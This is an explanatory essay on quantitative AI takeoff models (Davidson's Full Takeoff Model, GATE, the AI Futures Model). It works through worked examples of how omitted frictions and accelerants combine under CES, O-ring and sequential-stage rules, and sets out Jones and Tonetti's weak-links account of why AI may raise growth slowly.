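# Do the frictions and accelerants missing from AI takeoff models compound or cancel?

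## What AI takeoff models include and what they leave out

An AI takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capabilities, or their economic effects, grow once AI helps to improve AI. The models discussed here use methods from the economics of growth. They divide research and production into tasks, meaning steps that either people or machines can do, and machines take over more of those tasks as AI improves. Part of the extra output then goes into improving AI further, which creates a feedback loop. The speed of this loop affects how long governments and safety researchers would have between the first clear warnings and the arrival of systems that can do all the cognitive work people do.

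All of these models omit both frictions and accelerants. A friction makes real progress slower than a model without it predicts. For example, a hospital might spend two years on approvals before it lets a capable system near its patients. An accelerant makes real progress faster than a model without it predicts, as a new way of building AI that learns from far less data would. A model's net bias is the direction and size of the error that all its omissions produce together. If a model predicts that a transition will take three years but it really takes six, and the omissions account for the whole difference, its net bias is towards speed, by a factor of two. A long list of frictions cannot establish that bias on its own, because there may be an equally long list of accelerants.

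### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how many years will pass between AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. Davidson defines a cognitive task as any work that someone could do remotely or that happens inside a human brain, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. The model weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020.

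The central quantity is effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train an AI system multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Researchers measure calculation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. If the algorithms of 2025 get ten times as much out of each operation as those of 2020 did, one FLOP in 2025 counts as ten in 2020.

Davidson then ties effective compute to ability. In his best-guess scenario, a training run equivalent to 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms yields AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and one equivalent to 10^36 yields AI that can do them all. That is a 10,000-fold gap, or four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from one to eight orders plausible. The evidence is thin, and includes how much language models improved from one generation to the next and how ability varies with brain size in people and animals. The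 model treats better algorithms only as a reduction in the compute needed, so it can't separately represent a new paradigm (a basically different way of building AI).

The model then calculates how fast the largest training run crosses that distance. Effective compute in the run is the product of software quality, operations per dollar and dollars spent, so their growth rates add up. At each time step, the model calculates the share of tasks AI can do and assigns AI to that share in software research, hardware research and the production of goods and services. Software research improves the algorithms, hardware research makes computation cheaper, and higher output leaves more money to spend on chips. The next training run therefore uses more effective compute, and AI takes over more tasks.

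The loop can speed up or slow down. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* works through the case where AI has completely taken over software research and the stock of chips is fixed. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers need a year to double cumulative effort. Software has then improved by a factor of 2^r, and if r is above one, the same chips can run more than 2,000 researchers. The next doubling of effort takes twice as much work, but the workforce has more than doubled, so it takes less than a year. If r is below one, each doubling takes longer than the last. Davidson's central estimate of r is 1.25, not far above one, and in his simulations he varies it from 0.8 to 5.

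Davidson reached his headline estimate in stages. A toy calculation with no AI automation put takeoff at about eight years, assuming progress of half an order of magnitude a year across four orders of magnitude. Modelling human investment more carefully, including bottlenecks that the toy calculation ignored, lengthened this to about twelve years. Adding AI automation then cut it to about five. The toy calculation therefore left out frictions that added about four years and an accelerant that removed about seven, so its forecast was about three years longer than the full model's. This is weak evidence about the effect of whatever is still missing, because Davidson built the full model specifically to include AI automation.

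The headline figure of "about three years" comes from 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. The median time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks was 2.9 years, with one simulation in ten below 0.8 years and one in ten above 12.5. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical account that accompanies the interactive version, reports a median of 3.6 years, so the headline figure is approximate even for this one model.

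### Two successors

Epoch AI, a research institute, published *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) in 2025. Like Davidson's model, it includes effective compute and the gradual automation of tasks, and it differs mainly in how it models investment. Davidson assumes how fast investment grows, with spending rising faster after a "wake up", which in his best guess comes when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. GATE instead calculates investment from the decisions of an imaginary planner, who chooses how much to consume, invest in AI and invest in other capital to maximise the value of consumption over time.

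GATE also includes adjustment costs for expanding the stock of chips or other capital quickly, and it lets users add a fixed factor of production, such as land. An optional module makes the planner uncertain about how much compute automation will require, which would probably hold back investment. But Epoch AI lists large gaps in the model, including the lack of a separate role for data, new kinds of task that appear as old ones disappear, and productivity growth from research outside AI.

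The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is narrower and more detailed. It follows the automation of AI software research inside a leading project and separates two skills that the earlier models combine: coding and "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the first stage, AI takes over the project's coding. In the second, it comes to match the best human researcher's taste, and in the third, it improves itself without human researchers. Simulated outcomes for the last stage range from a takeoff of months to a loop that peters out until more chips arrive. Davidson and Epoch AI based their estimates of the compute needed for full automation on the human brain. The *AI Futures Model* instead extrapolates progress on a benchmark from the evaluation group METR, which measures AI systems by the length of the coding tasks they can complete. It leaves out data as a separate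 bottleneck and the automation of chip design and production.

The AI Futures modellers also reviewed the Full Takeoff Model. Compute and algorithms had both improved faster than Davidson expected, and newer data moves his model's median date for full cognitive automation from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. His three-year figure is best read as a 2023 result. Anyone can make this correction by updating the model's inputs, but net bias concerns factors the model has no inputs for.

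### The bottlenecks already inside

Critics sometimes write as if takeoff models had no friction in them at all. In fact all three contain bottlenecks, and in the Full Takeoff Model the main one sits in a formula that economists call the CES production function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". For two inputs X and Z it reads:

Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is output and a is the weight of the first input. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. When σ is above one, enough of either input can produce any level of output without the other. When σ is below one, both inputs are essential, and adding more of only one raises output only up to a limit. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes the older Cobb–Douglas function, in which adding more of one input has diminishing returns but can raise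 output without limit.

A bakery has one unit of bakers (X) and one unit of ovens (Z), which together produce one unit of bread. The two inputs have equal weights, and ρ = −0.5, so σ is two thirds. Doubling the ovens while the bakers stay the same raises output by about 37%. Ten times the ovens gives 2.3 times the bread, a thousand times gives 3.8 times, and an infinite number gives exactly four times. Under Cobb–Douglas, a thousand times the ovens would give about 32 times the bread.

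The Full Takeoff Model uses three CES functions, one each for software research, hardware research and the production of goods and services. Davidson's best guess for ρ between tasks is −0.5, the same value as in the bakery example. In a simple version without capital, suppose AI automates half of all tasks. People move to the other half and double their output there, so total output at least doubles. Even with unlimited AI on the automated half, total output rises at most eightfold. Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to 64. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and, at this value of ρ, by at most the cube of that.

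Capital adds a second bottleneck. Davidson assigns machines and equipment a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can do by thinking. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, if technology and physical capital stay fixed while cognitive labour grows without limit, GDP rises only about fourfold. The bakery arithmetic gives the same figure if capital replaces the bakers and AI labour replaces the ovens, because Davidson gives capital and cognitive labour equal shares of output. The figure is uncertain. In his summary, Davidson puts the ceiling at about sixfold and calls it a "wild guess", and lowering capital's weight in the formula from 0.5 to 0.4 is enough to raise the ceiling from fourfold to about sixfold.

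The ceiling on GDP also rises as technology and capital grow in the model, so the fourfold limit restricts what cognitive labour can do by itself at any given moment, not how large the economy eventually becomes. The limit is also much tighter for output than for research. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI labour with no extra capital would speed up progress in hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the chips needed for experiments play the role of capital.

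The model already includes bottlenecks, so a critic who cites "bottlenecks" in general has not identified an omission. The critic has to argue either that the model's bottlenecks are too weak, which is a dispute about σ, or that a particular bottleneck is missing.

### What "readily" hides

A definition can hide a friction, or include one that readers then count twice. Davidson says AI can "readily" perform a task only if the engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and organisations could finish them within a year if they made this a priority. A task that AI could do only after a firm had spent three years rebuilding its procedures does not count.

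In Davidson's framework, the friction of fitting AI into existing jobs shortens the measured takeoff rather than lengthening it. If partial automation is awkward, AI has to be very capable before it can readily do even 20% of tasks, and by then it may not be far from being able to do all of them. Davidson gives this as a reason to choose a smaller gap in effective compute between those two points.

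The definition counts tasks that AI could automate within a year, whether or not it has done so. The Full Takeoff Model includes no delay between when AI can readily automate a task and when it has automated it, and no time for displaced workers to move to the remaining tasks. Summaries can easily lose the distinction between what AI could do and what it has done. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the result as the time from AI that can do 20% of all human jobs to AI that can do 100%. But jobs are bundles of tasks, so AI that could readily do a fifth of cognitive tasks might have changed very few jobs.

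### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff, the speed at which AI systems improve as they approach and pass human ability, from impact takeoff, the speed at which their effects on the world grow. Impact takeoff could be measured, for instance, by how long annual GDP growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. His headline estimate of three years is for capability takeoff. He considers impact takeoff probably more important and also harder to forecast, and his figures for it don't account for various possible delays.

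Either AI capability or its impact can take off faster than the other. If regulation and caution keep capable systems out of most of the economy, and these barriers fall gradually over decades, impact takes off slowly even if capability takes off fast. If instead people adopt advanced systems much sooner after their development than they adopted crude ones, impact can take off faster than capability.

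An omission can therefore matter a great deal for GDP and very little for AI capability, or the reverse. One accelerant the Full Takeoff Model leaves out is AI's contribution to research outside software and chips, such as new materials, drugs and sources of energy. Including it would raise the level of technology, which the fourfold ceiling holds fixed, so it would directly affect GDP. It would affect AI capability only indirectly, because a richer world would spend more on computing. Even for GDP, Davidson expects a modest effect at first, because doubling research effort doubles only the rate of discovery, while doubling the inputs to production doubles output immediately.

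Models also omit the delay between developing AI and deploying it, which again mostly affects impact. Davidson doubts that this delay would be long in AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no wary customers to win over. Elsewhere it could be long, which would postpone AI's economic effects but could also bring them closer together. Suppose that capabilities take three years to go from the 20% mark to the 100% mark, and that firms need three years to put the weaker systems to use but only one year for the stronger ones. The first large effects then arrive three years later than the model predicts, and the full effects one year later, so the interval between them shrinks from three years to one. In this case, the model's dates are too early and its impact takeoff is too slow.

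## When many small frictions multiply, and when they do not

People tend to describe the joint effect of several frictions missing from a takeoff model in one of two ways. Some call the frictions weak links, meaning that the slowest task holds back everything else. Others say that the frictions compound, meaning that many small losses combine into a very large one. The two descriptions often appear together. In a Stanford talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explained weak links on a single slide with both the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link and the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. But these are separate claims, and the joint effects they imply for the same set of ten frictions can differ by more than a factor of seven.

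### Four ways to combine ten tasks

Suppose a product takes ten equally important tasks, and frictions hold each one at 80% of the level a frictionless model predicts. At least four plausible rules could combine those ten figures into one.

Under the O-ring rule, the task levels multiply, so output is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11. Under the strict minimum, output equals the level of the worst task, which is 0.8. The CES function also gives 0.8 for any elasticity of substitution σ, provided it has constant returns to scale. With constant returns, changing every input by some proportion changes output by the same proportion, and here every input has fallen by 20%. The last rule applies to stages that follow one another in time. A stage that runs at 80% speed takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as long, so ten of them take 25% longer and yield 80% as much per year.

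Three of the rules give the same result when all ten tasks are slow, but different results for a single friction. The table shows output as a share of its frictionless level, with σ = 0.3 for the CES function.

| Rule | One task at 80% | All ten at 80% | Nine at 80%, one repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-ring product | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Strict minimum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| CES, constant returns | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
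| Stages in sequence | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Under the strict minimum, the first friction causes the entire loss and the next nine add nothing, so a long list of equal frictions on different tasks should not sway anyone who believes in weak links in this strict sense. With CES or a sequence of stages, one friction causes a loss of 2% or 3%, and all ten together cause a loss of 20%. The O-ring rule is the only one under which each friction removes another 20% of what remains.

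The CES formula covers several of these rules, depending on the value of σ. As σ falls towards zero, it becomes the minimum. At σ = 0.5 it gives the same answers as the sequence of stages, if each stage keeps its own staff and equipment. At σ = 1 it becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each of the ten task levels to the power of one tenth and multiplies the results. These exponents add up to one, so output is again 0.8. In the O-ring function each exponent is one, so they add up to ten. Compounding therefore depends on returns to scale, while the amount that one weak task reduces output depends on σ.

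Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a growth model around tasks that they describe as weak links in the O-ring sense. But their production function is CES with constant returns, so while one slow task can severely hold back the economy, a 20% friction on every task lowers output by only 20%.

Trade between firms produces a milder kind of compounding. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, the working-paper version of a 2011 article by Charles Jones, treats it separately from weak links. Intermediate goods, which firms buy from other firms, account for about half of revenue. A less productive steelmaker raises costs for machine builders, who then charge the steelmaker more for machines. If productivity falls to 0.8 everywhere and intermediate goods make up half of costs, these rounds of higher costs raise 0.8 to the power 1/(1 − ½) = 2, so output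 falls to 0.64, which is lower than 0.8 but well above 0.11.

### Why Kremer's tasks multiply

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, introduced the product rule to explain, among other things, how small differences in workers' skill could lead to enormous differences in income between countries. In his model, a firm's expected output is:

E(y) = k^α · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · n · B

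Here n is the number of tasks, k is capital, α sets how quickly the returns to capital diminish, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital if nobody makes a mistake. The important term is q, the average share of its maximum value that the product keeps after a worker does a task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, a certain loss of 5% of its value, or a 50% chance of losing 10%.

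Kremer assumes that a mistake in one task reduces the value of the whole product, and that mistakes in different tasks are independent. The independence lets him multiply the averages. Suppose instead there is a 20% chance of a power cut that ruins all ten tasks at once. Each task still has a q of 0.8, but expected output is now 0.8 rather than 0.11.

Kremer also assumes that firms can't make up for poor quality with quantity, so two mediocre chefs don't replace one good one. If machine maintenance and accounting both become half as good across an economy, production falls by 75%, however good everyone else is.

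Many of the frictions in an AI takeoff don't fit these assumptions. A slow approval process delays a product without damaging it. Even real failures do less harm if people notice them in time. Kremer considers a variant in which tasks happen one after another and workers discard defective items before doing more work on them. His example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands only if the result was acceptable.

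With ten such stages and a q of 0.8 at each, only about 11 of 100 items survive. But the later stages handle fewer items, so the firm does about 446 units of work instead of 1,000. Output per unit of work is 24% of its frictionless level, rather than 11%. If workers can also redo a failed stage without losing the earlier work, each stage takes 1.25 attempts on average, and output per unit of work rises to 80%.

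An AI research project can contain all of these cases. An unnoticed data error that spoils a two-month training run is much like a faulty O-ring, while a failed software test may only require another attempt. Someone who treats ten 20% delays as undetected failures and multiplies them would predict an 89% loss when the real loss is 20%.

The number of tasks also depends partly on how a job is described. Kremer points out that one can treat a waiter's whole job as a single task with a q of 0.97, or split it into order-taking, serving and payment, each with a q of about 0.99. The product is the same either way. But splitting one friction into two and giving each part the full size of the original counts it twice. Ten frictions that each multiply output by 0.8 leave 0.11 of it, but if they are really five frictions, each listed twice, they leave 0.33.

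The product rule magnifies improvements too. Raising all ten qualities from 0.8 to 0.9 more than triples output, from 0.11 to 0.35. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also finds that gains are non-linear in AI quality, in a model where AI can carry out several consecutive steps of a job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that a worker who hands one task to a machine has more time for the rest. When qualities multiply, automating one task therefore changes how much a firm gains from automating the next, and firms may do best to automate several tasks together.

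### Making nine tasks free

Weak links have their largest effect when progress is uneven. Take the ten equal tasks again, this time without frictions, and suppose that AI makes nine of them free and unlimited while people still do the tenth. With equal weights, the CES function is:

Y = [(Y₁^ρ + … + Y₁₀^ρ)/10]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper uses σ = 0.3, a contested value that makes ρ equal to −7/3. Set each task level to one, so that output also starts at one. As the nine free tasks grow without limit, their terms shrink to zero, because ρ is negative. What remains is:

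Y = (Y₁₀^ρ/10)^(1/ρ) = 10^(σ/(1 − σ)) · Y₁₀

The exponent is 3/7, and 10^(3/7) is about 2.7. If the people who did the other nine tasks don't move to the tenth, Y₁₀ is still one, and unlimited output from those nine tasks raises total output only 2.7-fold.

But those people now have nothing useful to do. If they all move to the tenth task and do it as well as the people already there, Y₁₀ rises tenfold. Output then rises by a factor of 10 · 10^(3/7) = 10^(1/(1 − σ)), or about 27. Jones and Tonetti use both formulas. They hold the remaining tasks fixed in their opening illustrations and let labour concentrate on them in an appendix.

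The tenfold difference depends entirely on whether workers can move to other kinds of work. Accountants can't retrain as electricians in a month, so the lower figure is a better guide to the first years after a sudden advance and the higher one to the long run. In his talk, Jones says that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. With 20 equal links and σ = 0.3, output rises 2.3-fold if workers stay in their current work, which could be called modest, but 15-fold if they move.

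The results are also very sensitive to σ. At Davidson's value of two thirds, the gains rise from 2.7-fold and 27-fold to 100-fold and 1,000-fold. They fall to 1.8-fold and 18-fold at 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes to Jones and Tonetti.

The other rules give different answers. If the ten tasks are equal stages in sequence, making nine of them instantaneous cuts the total time from ten units to one, so output rises tenfold. Under the strict minimum, output doesn't rise if workers stay on their original tasks, but it rises tenfold if they all move to the remaining one. In the O-ring model, quality can't exceed one, so the nearest equivalent is to make nine of ten imperfect tasks perfect. If all ten start at 0.8, output rises from 0.11 to 0.8, or about 7.5-fold.

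### Frictions inside a feedback loop

These examples describe a single moment. In a takeoff model, this year's output affects next year's progress, so a friction can also slow everything that follows. Jones and Tonetti offer a simple equation for a loop of this kind:

dX/dt = g · X^Φ

X is income, which starts at one, g is its initial growth rate, and Φ measures how strongly the level of income feeds back into its own growth. Dividing both sides by X gives a growth rate of g · X^(Φ − 1). If Φ is exactly one, growth stays at g for ever. If Φ is above one, growth speeds up as income rises, and income becomes infinite at a definite date. To find that date, rearrange the equation as X^(−Φ) dX = g dt and integrate from X = 1 to infinity. The left side comes to 1/(Φ − 1) and the right side to g times the elapsed time, so:

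Explosion date = 1/((Φ − 1) · g)

No real economy becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying before the date at which its solution does. That date is still a convenient measure of how fast the loop runs.

In a scenario where machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, Jones and Tonetti get Φ = 2.06 and g = 4.2%. The formula then gives 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or about 22.5 years with these rounded inputs (they report 23). They call the formula a rough approximation, and the explosion takes about 40 years in their full simulation, so the formula is more useful for comparing frictions than for forecasting dates.

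Frictions multiply if each takes a share of what the previous one leaves. For example, a tenth of the research budget might go unspent, researchers might spend a tenth of their time on paperwork, and a tenth of their results might never reach anyone who could use them. Ten such frictions, each removing 10% of g, would reduce it to 0.9^10, or 35%, of its original value and move the explosion date from 22.5 years to about 64 years.

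If the ten frictions instead slow ten parallel inputs to research, and those inputs combine with constant returns, g falls by only 10% and the date moves to 25 years. The feedback loop alone doesn't make frictions compound. A constant reduction in g stretches the whole path uniformly, and the size of that reduction still depends on how the frictions combine.

A friction that gets worse as the economy advances is more serious, because it lowers Φ. A single 10% cut in Φ, from 2.06 to 1.85, moves the explosion date to 28 years, not much later than the same cut in g does. But six successive cuts move it to about 250 years, and a seventh takes Φ below one and prevents the explosion. Growth would then continue without accelerating. If Φ were 0.95, for example, growth would still be about 4.1% a year when income had doubled.

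Davidson's r, his measure of the returns to software research, has a similar threshold at one. His central estimate is 1.25, so a single missing friction that cut r by 20% would bring it down to the threshold. For a loop this close to its threshold, the number of missing frictions may matter less than whether any of them affects r.

The delay a friction causes also depends on when it acts. With Φ = 2.06, income takes nearly 12 of the 22.5 years to double, but only about two years to go from ten times its starting level to infinity. A friction that halves growth therefore adds nearly 12 years if it acts from the start until income has doubled, but only about two if it begins when income has reached ten times its starting level.

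### When an accelerant cancels a friction

An accelerant cancels a friction if it acts at the same point in the process and has the reciprocal size. If a friction slows a task by 20% and an accelerant then speeds it up by 20%, the task runs at 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of its original speed. To cancel the friction fully, the accelerant must speed the task up by 25%, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If the effects multiply, a task with ten 20% frictions and ten 20% accelerants runs at about 0.66 of its original speed.

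The second condition matters more. Suppose σ = 0.3 and workers can't move between tasks. If a friction halves one of the ten tasks, output falls from 1 to 0.865. Doubling the same task restores output to 1. Doubling a different task raises output only to 0.887, and even an unlimited supply of that other task raises it only to 0.892.

A broad accelerant can still compensate for a narrow friction, up to a point. In this example, speeding up all nine of the other tasks by 29% would bring output back to one. But even unlimited output on those nine would raise total output to only 2.7 times the level of the tenth. If the tenth task falls below 1/2.7 of its frictionless level, or about 37%, no speedup on the other nine can make up for it unless workers move to the tenth task.

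In the extreme case, an accelerant speeds up a task that isn't delaying the result, which economists call a non-binding task. Suppose a drug trial takes nine months, and a team spends three of those months preparing software to analyse the results. AI that writes the software instantly doesn't make the results arrive any sooner. If the team can't start on the software until the trial ends, the same AI cuts the total from twelve months to nine. In the paper that accompanies his talk, Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

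A task can become the bottleneck later, though, once something else has removed the current one. Bayesian Investor argues that σ will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck, and expects general-purpose robots to make that happen around 2030. Growth would then be limited by something more like energy shortages. If that forecast is right, robots are an accelerant that acts on the current bottleneck, and a model that leaves them out could be badly wrong even if it represents every other task well.

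Frictions and accelerants that are equal in number and size may not cancel if they affect different tasks. Suppose five of the ten tasks run at half speed and the other five at double speed, and workers can't move between tasks. If task levels multiply and have no upper limit, unlike quality in Kremer's model, the changes cancel exactly and output stays at one. Output falls to 0.8 if the tasks are stages in sequence, to 0.66 under CES with σ = 0.3, and to 0.5 under the strict minimum.

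It is hard to argue both that frictions compound and that accelerants elsewhere can't offset them, because the two claims rely on different rules. The product rule makes frictions compound, but it also lets accelerants on any task cancel them. Under a CES function with a low σ, accelerants on other tasks are nearly useless, but ten 20% frictions together slow progress by only 20%. Critics of takeoff models have a better argument when the effects are uneven across tasks. If σ is below one, a model that omits equally large frictions and accelerants on different tasks will still overestimate the speed of takeoff.

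### Twenty omissions with no known direction

The frictions discussed so far had known sizes. For most omissions from takeoff models, nobody knows the size, and for some, nobody knows whether they speed progress up or slow it down. Suppose a model has twenty independent omissions whose effects on speed multiply. The natural logarithm of each effect has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, so a typical omission makes progress faster or slower by a factor of about 1.2.

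The variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the total is 20 × 0.2² = 0.8, and its standard deviation is about 0.89. Converting back from logarithms gives a factor of e^0.89, or about 2.4. If the model predicts a takeoff of three years, the range within one standard deviation runs from about 1.2 to 7.3 years, and the true figure would fall outside it roughly a third of the time.

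That calculation already includes a good deal of cancellation. If all twenty omissions pushed in the same direction by 0.2 each, the error would be e^4, or about 55-fold. But the cancellation is only partial, and each further omission widens the range because the spread grows with the square root of the number of omissions.

Assuming that the omissions are independent is also generous. A public backlash against AI, for instance, could bring tighter regulation, lower investment and slower adoption at once. If every pair of omissions had a correlation of 0.3, the typical error would rise from 2.4-fold to about tenfold.

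A small average bias toward slowing or speeding progress would matter as much as the random spread. The spread grows with the square root of the number of omissions, while a consistent bias grows in proportion to the number. If the average omission slowed progress by 4.4%, twenty of them would slow it about 2.4-fold, as much as the random spread. A 4.4% bias is very hard to see in any single omission whose own effect is uncertain by 20%, so a forecaster could examine each of the twenty separately and miss a bias that more than doubles the length of the takeoff.

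## The case that weak links slow growth sharply

Economists can expect AI to improve quickly and still expect it to raise growth slowly. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, and thinks it could well accelerate growth. His argument is about impact takeoff, where he expects weak links to delay the large gains.

Jones points out that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet did not visibly change that rate. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. In his talk, Jones also mentions a more pessimistic reading, in which those inventions kept growth from slowing and AI is merely the next such invention.

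Jones thinks weak links may bring the risks of AI forward even as they delay its benefits. If one broken link can disable a whole chain, someone who used AI to hack the financial system could do enormous damage long before AI had much effect on GDP.

### From Baumol to essential tasks

The economist William Baumol set out the original argument in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). A simple example is an economy of 100 workers who want equal numbers of calculations and haircuts. At first each worker can do one calculation or one haircut an hour, so 50 people work at each, producing 50 pairs an hour. If calculation then becomes ten times as productive, nine people can do all of it while 91 cut hair, and output rises by 82%, to 91 pairs. A second tenfold improvement adds only 9%, and a third adds less than 1%. By then nearly everyone cuts hair, and the economy can grow only as fast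 as haircutting improves.

Haircuts also become more expensive relative to calculations, because barbers' wages have to keep up with what barbers could earn elsewhere. This effect, known as Baumol's "cost disease", depends on people wanting the two things in more or less fixed proportions. If they would happily accept more calculations in place of haircuts, spending would move towards calculations, which are improving quickly, and growth would speed up.

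Charles Jones used similar reasoning to explain poverty in his 2011 article, which also described how firms pass their costs on to one another. If inputs are complements, a failure in one, such as electricity, can hold back a factory even when its machines and workers are good.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, applied the weak-links argument to AI. As Jones and Tonetti describe it, the pace of automation is set outside the model, and neither machines nor people get better at any given task. Bottlenecks can restrain growth as long as some tasks need people. But growth can still explode if AI takes over every task in producing both goods and ideas, so the weak-links literature has allowed for explosive growth from the start.

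Benjamin Jones then considered research on its own in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). Research has essential tasks too, and he judges their importance by their share of research costs. Suppose AI makes tasks that account for half of those costs free and unlimited, and nothing else changes. Under a CES function, research output doubles if σ is 0.5 and rises by 35% if σ is 0.3. This is the most important application of weak links for takeoff models, because their feedback loop runs through research.

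### Machines that improve faster than people

Jones and Tonetti turned these ideas into a model they could fit to American data. The figures below come from version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, unless another version is named. According to its title page, the numbers may change.

The model has a fixed list of tasks, and a CES function with σ = 0.3 combines them into output, so every task is essential. Within a task, however, machines and people are perfect substitutes:

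Yᵢ = ψₖᵢ · Kᵢ + ψₗᵢ · Lᵢ

Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labour that firms assign to task i, and the two ψ terms are how much of the task one unit of each can do. A combine harvester can replace people who thresh grain by hand, but extra threshing cannot replace the lorry that takes the grain to market.

Firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. For example, a worker who costs $20 an hour and completes ten units in that time costs $2 per unit. A machine that costs $30 an hour and completes twelve units costs $2.50 per unit, so the firm keeps the worker. If an improved machine completes fifteen units for the same $30, it also costs $2 per unit, and any further improvement would lead the firm to switch.

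The firm saves nothing on the day it switches, because the machine and the worker then cost the same. Its savings grow later because machines improve faster than people do. If the machine's productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than the worker's, and wages and machine prices stay the same, after twenty years the task will cost about half as much as it would with a worker.

How much growth comes from automation depends on what "automation" includes. If it means only switching to machines, Jones and Tonetti prove that it contributes nothing, provided that firms switch when costs are equal. If it also includes later improvements in the machines, it may account for most of the growth.

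### What a freeze in 1950 would have cost

To measure this broader contribution, they start from total factor productivity, or TFP, which is output relative to the combined quantity of labour and capital. In their model it grows as follows:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of costs × (machine progress − labour progress)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any productivity growth from other sources. Two of the terms come from government statistics for US private business, where TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share of costs averaged 35% between 1950 and 2023.

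Jones and Tonetti have to infer the baseline. When machines take over some tasks, the same workforce concentrates on fewer tasks, so labour looks more productive even if nobody has improved at any task. They estimate that machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, this concentration adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 points a year, to the growth of measured labour productivity. Measured productivity grew by 2.3% a year, so subtracting the 2.4 points leaves a baseline of about −0.1%.

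The result that people have not improved at all since 1950 is less odd than it sounds, because the statisticians had already removed the effect of longer schooling. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate without a computer would invert a matrix much better today than in 1950. If the baseline for people is slightly negative, machines must account for all of the TFP growth. Because machines make up only 35% of costs, they must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

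This inference assumes that machines tend to take over tasks on which labour costs are above average. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking, are often hard for them. Under this assumption, the baseline is at most −0.1% and the gap between machine and labour progress is at least 3.6 points.

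They then imagine that firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving at the historical rate. The tasks automated by then would have become so cheap that they made up almost none of the economy's costs. Capital's share, which actually rose to 42% by 2023, would have fallen nearly to zero, and further improvement in machines would have made almost no difference. The economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth.

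The loss is smaller in most of the individual industries. It is 28% in agriculture, where the freeze also starts in 1950. With a freeze in 1987, it is 20% in computers, 50% in retail and in software, and 57% in motor vehicles. Later freezes leave less time for losses to build up. The exercise also assumes that inventors would have kept improving machines just as fast even though no one could use them for anything new, which the two economists acknowledge might not hold.

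This result implies that automation had a large effect in the past, since nearly all growth came from moving tasks to machines. For AI, it implies that even dramatic progress on tasks machines already do adds little to growth, which depends on automating new tasks.

### Infinite productivity on part of the economy

Jones and Tonetti illustrate the point with an extreme case. Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, while the quantity of every other task stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of:

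(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so infinite software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by 0.9% at their preferred value of 0.3. When Jones says in his talk that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share, he is assuming σ = 0.5.

They assume that cognitive work as a whole, meaning tasks that someone could do remotely with a computer, earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. In their calculation, infinite productivity on all these tasks raises GDP by 18%, or 19% with less rounding. The gain would be 50% if σ were 0.5, and 125% if σ were two thirds, the value Davidson uses.

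Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, gives the same 19% rise in GDP for a much larger change, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs. The post describes the calculation as purely illustrative. The formula produces 19% if σ is 0.2 but 35% if σ is 0.3, so a small change in σ matters a lot even when σ is low.

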